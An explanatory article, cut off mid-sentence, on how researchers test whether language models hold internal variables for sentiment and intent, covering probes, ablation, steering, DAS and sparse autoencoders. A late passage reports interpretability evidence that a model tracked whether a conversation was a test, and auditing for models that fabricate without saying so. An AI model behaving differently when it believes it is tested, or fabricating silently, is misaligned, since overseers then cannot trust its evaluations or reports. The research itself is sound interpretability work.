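# Sentiment and intent as internal variables of language models: the evidence

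## What would it mean for a chatbot to represent sentiment or intent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer people. Popular accounts often say that chatbots identify "parameters" of a message, such as its sentiment, intent and context. In an explainer for Fox News, Scheckwitz writes that a chatbot "can understand the intent of the conversation" and mentions sentiment analysis as one of the processes involved. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model contains such things as quantities that someone could find and measure.

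Suppose a person types, "Great, the update deleted my files again." The most emotionally charged word, "Great," is praise, but the message as a whole is a complaint, so its sentiment is negative. The communicative intent, or what the sender wants the message to achieve, is not stated. The sender may want the files back, a way to block the next update, or just some sympathy. Context would help a reader choose among these: what the two sides have already said, whether the chatbot belongs to the company that made the software, and the earlier loss that "again" refers to.

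Suppose the chatbot answers a sarcastic complaint about an update by saying it is glad the update is working well. The model may not have marked the message internally as a complaint, or it may have done so and still produced a cheerful reply. These two faults look identical from outside but would need different repairs. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes a similar imagined case, in which the language model BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical and a researcher explains that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. Nobody can check that explanation without first settling what it means for a network to take a word for a verb. Likewise, nobody can check the claim that a chatbot "misses the sarcasm" without first settling what it would mean for the chatbot to register it.

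### Parameters and activations

The word "parameter" is confusing here because it already has another meaning in machine learning. The University of Washington's *UW researchers answer common questions about language models like ChatGPT* (2024) defines it as a value in the model's mathematical function that training can adjust. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), developers start with random parameters, have the model predict the next word of a text, and use a separate algorithm to adjust the parameters so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. The model repeats this process trillions of times. After training, the parameters, also called weights, stay fixed. They are the same whether the next message is about lost files or a soup recipe, so none of them can be the sentiment of one message.

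The activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text, change from message to message. The popular claim is about these activations. It describes a property of the text or the situation that they encode, and "internal variable" is a better name for such a property.

*A Full Description of an LLM*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, shows the scale of a real model by describing Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters Meta released. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,256. The model looks up each token in a dictionary that gives a list of 16,384 numbers. The lists then pass through 126 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and another step transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's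 list into a probability for every item in the vocabulary, and one of those items becomes the next piece of the reply. The numbers in the lists are called activations, and a text of a thousand tokens enters the first layer as about 16.4 million of them. The dictionary itself holds about 2.1 billion parameters, and *A Full Description of an LLM* warns against confusing the two counts.

Each layer computes an adjustment to a token's list of numbers and adds it, so a running total passes from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because every layer reads from it and adds to it, it is the natural place to look for a variable that several parts of the network might share. The attention step uses only the current token and earlier ones. If the message opens the conversation, the model has no evidence of sarcasm at the token "Great", because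 "deleted" comes later. Any variable for the sentiment of the whole message therefore has to form at a later token.

Nor does a variable need an activation to itself. It may lie across thousands of them, and the way to read it is then to multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here the h's are the activations at one token, and the w's are fixed numbers that a researcher works out and that are not part of the model. Such a fixed combination is called a direction. A toy network with two activations per token shows how a direction can separate praise from complaints when no single activation can. If praise produces the pairs (5, 3) and (1, −1), and complaints produce (3, 5) and (−1, 1), no cut-off on either number alone separates the two groups, but the first number minus the second is 2 for both pieces of praise and −2 for both complaints.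 Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* compares patterns of this kind to rulers that measure how much of a concept the model registers in a piece of text. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across a range of models, one direction captures most of the distinction between positive and negative.

### The senses of sentiment, intent and context

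"Sentiment" can refer to several things, so a measure of it is of little use until we know which one it measures. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) separates tasks that often go under one name. A system may try to infer what the writer feels, what the writer is trying to convey, or what a reader thinks the writer feels. It may also try to infer the writer's attitude toward a target such as a product, the feelings the text evokes in the reader, or the feelings of someone the text mentions. Or it may measure only how emotional the language is, regardless of whose emotion it is.

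The message about the update gets different results on several of these. Valence is how positive or negative an emotion or statement is. The word "great" has positive valence, but the text as a whole has negative valence. The sender's attitude to the update is hostile, and their feeling might be fury or tired amusement. If the message had added that a colleague found it all hilarious, it would also contain a second person's feeling, opposite to the first. Mohammad notes that many systems measure only the language, even though their stated goal is one of the other tasks. That may be good enough for customer reviews, where people who dislike a product mostly say so in negative words, but it doesn't show how such a system handles sarcasm or a story with two characters. Mohammad says flatly that a machine can never infer a person's true emotional state. A variable inside a language model could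 at most track the feeling that the text gives grounds to infer.

"Intent" has at least three meanings, which have less in common than the senses of sentiment do. Companies that build customer-service bots use the word for a category of request on a list drawn up in advance. Botnation's *How chatbots work* explains that such a bot compares the incoming sentence with stored examples and gives every intent a confidence score between 0 and 1. The bot answers if a score is above a set threshold and otherwise hands the conversation over. The message about the update might score highly for "report a fault" or "recover files", if the builder had listed those intents.

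Communicative intent is harder to reduce to a list. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, takes the idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it. In one of Kwon's examples, a person presents a home-made birdhouse and adds that it works now. The person wants some recognition if they have just said they are proud of it, and an evaluation if they have just asked for blunt criticism, even though the line about the birdhouse is identical in both cases.

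In safety research, "intent" usually means harmful intent, a wish to use the chatbot's help to do damage. The label generally applies to the request rather than to a known person. A question about how to wipe a computer remotely might come from an administrator who has lost a laptop or from an employee with a grudge, and whoever labels the dataset sees only the text. All three senses concern the person writing to the chatbot; whether a model has plans or aims of its own is a separate question.

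In the narrow sense, context is the text that the model receives along with the latest message, including earlier turns and any instructions from the developer. A model has this by construction. In the wider sense, context is the situation in which somebody wrote the message, and the model has access to this only as far as the text reveals it. The interesting claim is that the activations encode context in the wider sense, for example by representing an earlier loss that nobody has described but that a word like "again" implies.

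### Decodable, abstract, used

Even with these senses distinguished, "the model represents sentiment" combines three claims, and a study can support one without bearing on the others.

The weakest is that the property is decodable: someone who sees only the activations can work out the sentiment of the text, usually with a simple classifier called a probe. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, states the underlying condition in terms of mutual information. For activations R and a property Z,

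I(R, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

where H(Z) is the average surprise on learning the value of Z, and H(Z | R) is the surprise that remains once R is known. If half of all messages are complaints, H(Z) is one bit. Activations that always reveal which messages are complaints leave no surprise, so they carry the full bit; activations that have no connection with complaints carry nothing.

Being able to decode sentiment from a network's activations is a weak test of whether the network represents it. The network computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the text's sentiment than the text itself does. But the network can put that information into a form that a simple calculation can extract. Decodability is therefore evidence of how the activations arrange the information, but only weak evidence of what the network has worked out.

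A stronger claim is that the decoded property is abstract, meaning that the probe detects the sentiment itself and not the wording that usually goes with it. A probe that responds only to words common in complaints, such as "refund" and "broken", will sort most reviews correctly without detecting sentiment. To tell these cases apart, researchers vary the wording and the property independently. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts that describe the same events but differ in sentiment and manner of telling. Kwon tested a probe for communicative intent on phrasings absent from its training data, where a classifier that counted words did no better than chance. Abstraction is a matter of degree, since a probe may work on new phrasings and still fail on a new topic or kind of text.

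The strongest claim is that the model uses the variable. Yetman illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had in stock, but a traveller uses only the information about the streets to choose a route. Similarly, a probe may find information in the activations that has no effect on the reply. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

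Kwon's results show that a person's intent can be decodable from a model's internal state even when the model's default replies often don't follow it. In one small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe distinguished people who wanted recognition from people who wanted evaluation, and it made no errors on wordings new to it. The intent was therefore decodable, and abstract at least across phrasings. Yet when people wanted recognition, only about 65% of the model's replies respected that, and the rest offered feedback that nobody had asked for. Conversely, a network might use a representation that is not abstract at all, for example by letting the bare word "terrible" drive its answer.

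Philosophers who define representation for these systems make similar distinctions. Harding points out that machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation, which makes it trivially true that a model represents everything it processes. Harding instead requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the system use this information to perform its task, and that the activations be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Yetman keeps close versions of the first two criteria but drops the third. Yetman observes that a map with the highways right and everything else wrong will still guide a driver who stays on the highways, so success is less closely tied to accuracy than the third criterion implies.

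Asking what would count as an error is a good way to tell whether a study has found a variable for the sender's sentiment or one for positive wording. A positive value on "Great, the update deleted my files again" is an error only if the variable represents the sender's sentiment.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

If we ask a chatbot for the sentiment of the message, it will very probably answer "negative". By the last layer, its activations must then favour that word, but this shows only which answer the chatbot is about to give, not what led to it.

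The classic example is a look-up table, which pairs every input with a suitable output. Ned Block and John Searle both used such tables in thought experiments in the early 1980s, and Yetman takes up the question for language models. A large enough table could retrieve any finite set of correct answers that a system could produce by reasoning with internal variables. A table that paired this exact message with "negative" would pass the test.

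Real lookup tables fail on new inputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman therefore gives weight to tests with unfamiliar material. In one, Patel and Pavlick showed a model sixty pairings of numerical colour codes with colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. When they shifted the whole scheme, so that every pairing was new but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%, which is hard to explain as simple retrieval.

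It still does not identify the variable behind a particular answer. Yetman considers a looser kind of table that matches inputs by resemblance, so that a translation program that has not encountered "kitty" groups it with "kitten" because the two share pairs of letters. Yetman counts those stored groupings as representations, which seems fair, but they represent spelling. A chatbot could likewise group the message about the update with other complaints about lost data and get the sentiment right without a variable for sentiment in general.

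Asking a model about sentiment is also unreliable because the question becomes part of the text. The model may work out the sentiment when asked for it but not when a user just complains. A poor reply is also unreliable evidence that the model doesn't represent what the user wants. In Kwon's experiment, the model offered unwanted criticism even though its activations clearly distinguished what the person wanted.

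Even when all three claims hold, they do not imply that the chatbot feels anything. A clerk can recognize that a letter is angry and send it to the right desk without feeling angry. Yetman's central examples of representation, such as the brain's map of its surroundings and its parsing of a sentence, operate without anyone being aware of them. The most detailed study of emotion in a deployed chatbot, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), found directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence what the model does. The paper states that this does not imply any subjective experience.

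## How do researchers look for such a variable?

The usual search has five steps. Researchers collect texts that differ in the property, record a model's activations on them, fit a direction that separates the two groups, and test it on texts not used in the fitting. Finally, they change the activations along that direction and observe the output. The first four steps can show that the property is decodable from the activations and, if the test texts are good enough, that the direction tracks something more abstract than wording. Only the fifth gives evidence about whether the model uses that direction.

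### Choosing texts, a layer and a token

A fitted direction can pick up any difference between the two groups of texts, including unintended ones. If every complaint in a collection is about software and all the praise is about restaurants, the direction may separate software from restaurants. Researchers therefore often write their texts from a template. Tigges and colleagues used a short film review with gaps for an adjective and a verb, and filled both gaps with positive words or both with negative ones.

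The choice of contrast matters even when the topic is fixed. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that marks correct answers. They first compared questions followed by the correct answer with the same questions followed by nothing. In the model Gemma-2-2B, selecting answers with the resulting direction was 27.6% accurate on a four-option multiple-choice test, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 66.5% when they derived the direction by comparing correct answers with wrong ones. The first direction mostly reflected whether an answer was present. It also varied less from one example to the next than the second, so consistency across examples does not show that a direction tracks the intended property.

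Researchers must also choose which layer and token to probe. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so an exhaustive search of a thousand-token text would require 126,000 probes, one for each combination of layer and token. Common shortcuts are to use a layer near the middle and the last token, the only one whose activations can reflect the whole text. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter by using probes to predict a model's next move as it reasoned through simple grid mazes. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, but choosing informative tokens over random ones raised it by 12 to 16 percentage points at every layer. A researcher who probes the wrong token may therefore miss a variable that a probe could detect at another token.

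### Fitting a direction

The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average of the activations over the positive texts and μ₋ the average over the negative ones. Dividing d by its length gives a direction u of length 1. A text with activations h has the score u·h, which is the sum of its activations weighted by the numbers in u. The natural cut-off, c, is halfway between the scores of the two averages.

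Suppose a model has only two activations per token. Two positive texts lie at (3, 1) and (2, 3), and two negative texts at (−1, 1) and (−2, 3). The averages are (2.5, 2) and (−1.5, 2), their difference is (4, 0), and u is (1, 0). A text's score is therefore its first activation, and the cut-off is 0.5, midway between 2.5 and −1.5. A new text at (1.5, 4) scores 1.5, so it is classified as positive. Its second activation is higher than that of any text in the training set, but this doesn't affect the score.

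A logistic probe gets its weights by training:

P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The training procedure adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that positive texts get probabilities near 1 and negative texts get probabilities near 0. On the four texts above, it converges on a different direction, (2, 1), provided that nothing penalises large weights. Twice the first number plus the second is 7 for both positive texts and −1 for both negative ones, so this sum does not vary within either group. With w = (1, 0.5) and b = −1.5, for example, the probe gives both positive texts a probability of 0.88, both negative texts 0.12, and the new text 0.88.

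In real models the two methods can agree more closely than in this toy example. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine of (1, 0) and (2, 1) is 0.89. Tigges and colleagues got 0.99 for their two sentiment directions in the first layer of a small GPT-2 model. When Armstrong and colleagues applied both methods to the same fifty examples, the accuracies were within 2.1 percentage points of each other.

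Both methods assume that the property lies along a line. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, states it formally in terms of counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept. However, Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that if a network's activations were just a sum of one direction per concept, the sum could not record order. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would come out the same, as would a message about a furious customer and a cheerful clerk and one about a cheerful customer and a furious clerk. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks bind each concept to a role, such as subject or object, before adding. If so, a single direction for anger would miss whose anger it is.

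### What can fool a probe

A linear probe has one weight per activation, so in a large model with 16,384 activations per token, it can nearly always separate a hundred texts perfectly, however they are labeled. Testing on new texts exposes this, but a probe can still score well by luck. Suppose a researcher tests on 40 texts, half of them positive, and reports the best of 32 layers. If the probes at all 32 layers were guessing independently, the best would still score about 66% on average. One control is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. A real result has to beat the score from the shuffled labels. Researchers can also choose the layer using separate texts, and Armstrong and colleagues set aside a fifth of their examples for this.

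A probe can also learn the task by itself and take little from the network except which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on the language model ELMo. For comparison, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 meaningless tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing the network had learned about grammar could help with this control task, so a probe could solve it only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

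A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity; it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorised nearly all the answers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but probes on the second were more selective, which suggests that those on the first relied more on the identity of the word.

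Control tasks remain a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline. They fit sentiment less well because, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, they suit properties of single words, and it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences.

The most likely shortcut for a probe of sentiment or intent is vocabulary. The control is a lexical baseline, a second classifier trained on the same texts but given only which words occur in them. If it does as well as the probe, the experiment hasn't shown that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. Belinkov describes two related baselines, a probe on word vectors that ignore context and a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Even a random network preserves a good deal of information about its input, so a probe on the trained network has to do better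 than one on the random copy. Dimofte and colleagues used a stricter check for readings at single tokens. They excluded every word for a direction of travel, such as "left", along with the two tokens on either side of it, and their main result held.

Randomly splitting one set of templates into training and test texts does little to solve the vocabulary problem, because both halves contain the same words. It is better to test on new wordings, as Tigges and colleagues did when they fitted their direction on adjectives only and tested it on verbs. New topics and tasks are a harder test. The direction that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on science questions also worked on related school subjects, but it failed on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for the different kinds of question were nearly at right angles, so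 the models may have several variables for correctness rather than one.

Researchers use matched pairs of sentences, which are meant to differ only in the property being studied. "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible" match in length and grammar, but a classifier that only counts words can still tell them apart. It has to give "The soup was good, not bad" and "The soup was bad, not good" the same score, because they contain exactly the same words. A probe that can tell apart the sentences in pairs of this second kind must be using more than word counts.

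### Ablation

A probe that passes all these tests still does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers fit the probe after the model is trained, and, as Belinkov notes, the fitting does not take the model's predictions into account.

Directional ablation tests for use by setting the score to a fixed value and leaving everything else alone:

h′ = h − (u·h − c)u

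The fixed value c may be zero, an average over many texts or, as here, the midpoint between the groups. In the two-dimensional example, the new text moves from (1.5, 4) to (0.5, 4), so its sentiment score is now at the midpoint, neither positive nor negative. The same ablation moves the four training texts to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 3), with one positive and one negative text at each point, so no probe could tell the groups apart. However, the old logistic probe still classifies the new text as positive, because 2 × 0.5 + 4 = 5, which is above its cut-off of 3. Researchers therefore check an ablation with a new probe fitted after the ablation.

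Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to test whether BERT relies on the information that probes find in it. For each grammatical property, they fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no new probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from its final activations. Probes identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Probes identified fine-grained parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much word prediction worsened after the removal. BERT may well use phrase boundaries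 in earlier layers, but its last step apparently doesn't depend on them, even though probes can easily detect them there.

Removing hundreds of directions will damage a network whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions, which for parts of speech lowered word prediction to 56.5%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The procedure removed 765 of BERT's 768 directions, and the control failed because removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones. They then tried mean differences, which need only one direction per tag. Removing these 45 directions lowered word prediction to 65.4%, while removing 45 random ones left it at 93.9%. This still supports the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech,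 but the effect is much smaller than the original figures suggested.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces activations from one text with those from another. A researcher runs the model on text A, stores the activations at some point in the network, and copies them in at the same point while the model processes text B. If the output for B changes to suit A, the copied activations matter for it. The researcher can copy the whole list of activations or, to test a single direction, only the score along it:

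h_B′ = h_B + (u·h_A − u·h_B)u

Patching the negative text at (−1, 1) into the new text at (1.5, 4) along u replaces the new text's first number with the negative text's and leaves the second unchanged, giving (−1, 4).

Steering needs no second text. It adds a multiple of the direction, usually at each token while the model writes:

h′ = h + αu

With α = −2, the new text moves from (1.5, 4) to (−0.5, 4). Its score of −0.5 is below the cut-off, so the reading flips from positive to negative. The logistic probe scores the same point at exactly 3, its own cut-off, which gives neither reading. The flip follows from the arithmetic and would happen in any network, so the evidence has to come from what the model writes next.

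Adding a probe's direction to the model's activations often doesn't change what the model writes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe identified the true answer from the activations without error. But adding small multiples of the probe's direction, up to 8.6% of the activation vector's typical length, had no consistent effect on how truthfully the model answered. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical questions, where the probe's confidence on a question was unrelated to how much steering helped. Erasing the direction made the model's answers worse, so the model did depend on it. But most of the signal overlapped with other things the model needed for the task, and steering along such a direction changes those too.

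*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) both found that steering tends to work better when the two groups of texts overlap less along the direction. *Signatures of Steerability* leaves open whether the smaller overlap makes steering work better or something else causes both.

Steering sometimes works when reading fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied directions that specify a task for the model. Adding one could make the model give the right answer even when the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to earlier layers to get their likely output words, could not find that answer at any layer. The study then tried a more flexible probe on ten such cases. The probe found the answer in five, and no method found it in the other five.

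### When a direction works but the model does not rely on it

A successful intervention shows that the model can respond to a change along a direction, but not that ordinary texts produce such changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a model can respond to changes that ordinary texts don't produce. A second toy network, with two activations, illustrates this.

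Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every text, but later layers would respond if it changed, with praise for positive values and complaints for negative ones. Patching both activations from a negative text into a positive one changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and the output stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal, u = (0.71, 0.71), replaces the positive text's score of 0.71 with the negative text's score of −0.71, which changes (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second activation now has a value that no text gives it, and the output becomes a complaint.

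The diagonal separates positive from negative texts, and patching along it flips the output, so it would pass both a probe test and an intervention test. Yet in this network sentiment never reaches the output through these activations. Makelov and colleagues call the second activation's route a dormant pathway. They found similar cases in real transformers, both in a task about which of two names should finish a sentence and in factual recall. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem than a layer's inner activations.

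Steering can also mislead, even along a good direction, because a large enough push takes the activations outside the range that any text produces. The safest check is to also replace all the activations at the same place with those from a negative text. If this doesn't change the output, a strong effect from steering along one direction can't be explained by sentiment that the model was already passing through that place.

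### Distributed alignment search

Mean differences and logistic probes choose a direction by how well it separates texts. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, chooses one by its effect on the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model, such as "the sentiment of the review determines the next word", and prepares pairs of texts for which this model predicts what should happen when the variable changes. The search then repeats four operations:

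1. Rotate the activations of both texts into a new set of axes.
2. Copy the value on the chosen axis, or axes, from one text to the other.
3. Rotate back, run the rest of the network, and compare the output with the prediction.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the output comes closer to the prediction.

The weights of the language model never change. With a single axis, the second operation is the patching formula above, except that the search is still learning the direction u. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the final output matches the prediction.

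A perfect score can still mislead researchers about what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to classify whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found what looked like a variable for "the first word implies the second", with an accuracy of 100%, but this variable split into two stored words, with no sign that the network had yet computed the relation between them. DAS also reached 100% in another network, which classified whether two pairs of symbols were alike in being equal or unequal. There, the variable for "these two are equal" did not split into its parts, so it was abstract in a way the first was not.

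DAS also tends to find directions whose effect is too large. Tigges and colleagues measured effects on a scale where patching all the activations scores 100%, and their best sentiment direction from DAS scored 109.8%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tried to explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction moves the output by 3 units and the whole moves it by 1, everything else must move it back by 2. With one film-review template in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found that a DAS direction in the last activations before the output moved the model's preference between "great" and "terrible" about three times as far as switching the whole review did.

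Most of the excess came from the training goal. The usual goal keeps rewarding larger effects, so the search favours directions that overshoot. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the goal, to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers had often taken a larger effect as a sign that DAS had isolated a variable more cleanly, but that inference no longer holds. DAS can still locate variables, but its scores mean little unless the study also reports the effect of patching everything.

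### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far find only what the researcher thought to look for, a limit that Belinkov stresses for probes. Sparse autoencoders start without a list of properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations h as a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

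The function σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second counts the non-zero numbers in z, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Every position in z is a feature with its own direction in the activations, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. For the message about the deleted files, perhaps a few dozen features would be active, and one of them might represent complaints.

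The features come without names, so researchers, or more often another language model, look at the texts on which a feature is active and propose a label. They then test how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a warning from researchers at OpenAI that this test cannot distinguish a label that captures what the feature does from one that captures something that merely accompanies it. For example, a feature labeled "complaint" may actually respond to the word "refund". The controls used for probes are just as necessary here.

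Sparse autoencoders have done no better than ordinary probes at reading a known property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and recognising happy tweets. For each task, they used validation texts to choose the best probe, first from five standard kinds and then from the same five plus a probe on sparse features. The sparse probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. Including it brought no average gain when training texts were scarce, when one label was rare, or when some labels were wrong. On texts of a different kind from the training set, the sparse probe often did worse than plain logistic regression.

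Steering results have improved since then. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, found that sparse features worked less well than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute much of this to poor feature labels. When they used texts that people had already tagged to match features to topics, steering worked almost as well as a light form of retraining, though simply asking the model to include the topic still worked better. This gain depended on labelled texts, which a plain probe also needs. The remaining reason to use sparse autoencoders is to discover properties that nobody has yet thought to label.

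### Putting activations into words

Several newer methods produce words directly, and the simplest of these are lenses. The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens by first estimating how a small change at an early layer usually affects the last layer. It then lists the words that the activations make the model more likely to output.

Dimofte and colleagues compared this lens with a linear probe in their maze experiment. They used each to predict which of four moves GPT-OSS-20B was about to make, at the tokens where the lens put most weight on words about direction. Although the lens was a good guide to where the model was working on directions, it predicted the move correctly only 26.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The probe, applied to the same activations, was right 80.0% of the time.

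Other methods train a language model to describe activations in whole sentences. Some of these models, called activation oracles after the title of *Activation Oracles* (2025), answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. The researcher inserts the activations into its input at reserved places and asks, for instance, whether the writer is annoyed. A "no" may reflect the oracle's limits, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

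Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describe activations without being asked questions about them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that one model turns an activation into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and joint training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. This training does not require every statement in the description to be true. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions of Claude models' activations were informative but also contained false claims about the text the model had been reading, and more training did not make such claims less frequent.

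Two later studies tried to address this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the describing model against the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather than a single one, as in the original method. In three model families, this kept the descriptions just as useful and slowed the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions help an auditor notice problems, such as a model being misled by a hint or making something up without saying so. Their changes to the method improved the results and reduced false claims. Performance on every test rose early in training, but on some tests it later fell.

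When applied to sentiment, these methods have the same problem that Hewitt and Liang found in probes, on a larger scale, because the describing model is itself a capable language model. If the activations preserve only the words "deleted my files", it can infer that the user is probably upset and include that in the description. The description would be correct even if the original model had formed no variable for the user's mood. Outside checks can help. In one case, descriptions indicated that a model was treating a conversation as a test. Researchers then steered the model toward and away from that state and edited the prompts to look more realistic, and the descriptions changed as expected each time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts this as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use.

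## Why would predicting text produce one?

In the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict the next token, and nobody tells it which texts are complaints. A variable for sentiment could form anyway, because the words of a text share causes. Someone's hatred of a film affects many of the words in their review, so a model that infers the hatred from the first few words can predict the later ones better.

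### The gain from inferring a hidden cause

Take a collection of film reviews, half of them negative and half positive. The word "dull" is four times as likely to appear in a negative review as in a positive one. At some later point in the review, the next word is "terrible" with probability 0.10 if the review is negative and 0.01 if it is positive. A program that has read nothing yet should average the two:

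P(terrible) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

Once "dull" appears, the odds that the review is negative rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8:

P(terrible | dull) = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.082

The calculation assumes that "dull" affects the probability of "terrible" only through the review's sentiment. If the next word is "terrible", the new forecast lowers the surprise from 4.18 bits to 3.61, and training rewards lower surprise.

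The same 0.8 improves the forecasts for "refund", "masterpiece" and any other word whose frequency depends on sentiment. If "lifeless" is three times as likely in negative reviews, and otherwise unrelated to "dull", reading it as well raises the odds that the review is negative to 12 to 1 and the forecast for "terrible" to 0.093. Each such clue adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, which can be kept as a running total. A transformer is well suited to this calculation because its residual stream is also a running total.

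But good prediction alone does not prove that a network contains a variable for sentiment. A look-up table that stored 0.082 as the probability of "terrible" after "dull" would make the same prediction without one.

Twenty clue words can appear in more than a million combinations. Memorising the correct forecast for each combination takes far more capacity than tracking sentiment, which needs only one weight per clue word. A network with limited capacity therefore benefits from tracking sentiment, though it might instead learn something in between, such as one running total for "terrible" and a separate one for "refund". Only evidence from inside the network can distinguish these possibilities.

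### Transformers trained on hidden processes

With real reviews, nobody knows exactly what an ideal predictor would infer at each word. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, avoided this problem by generating the training data themselves. They used hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The transformers received only the symbols. An ideal observer who knows the machine's rules can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol x:

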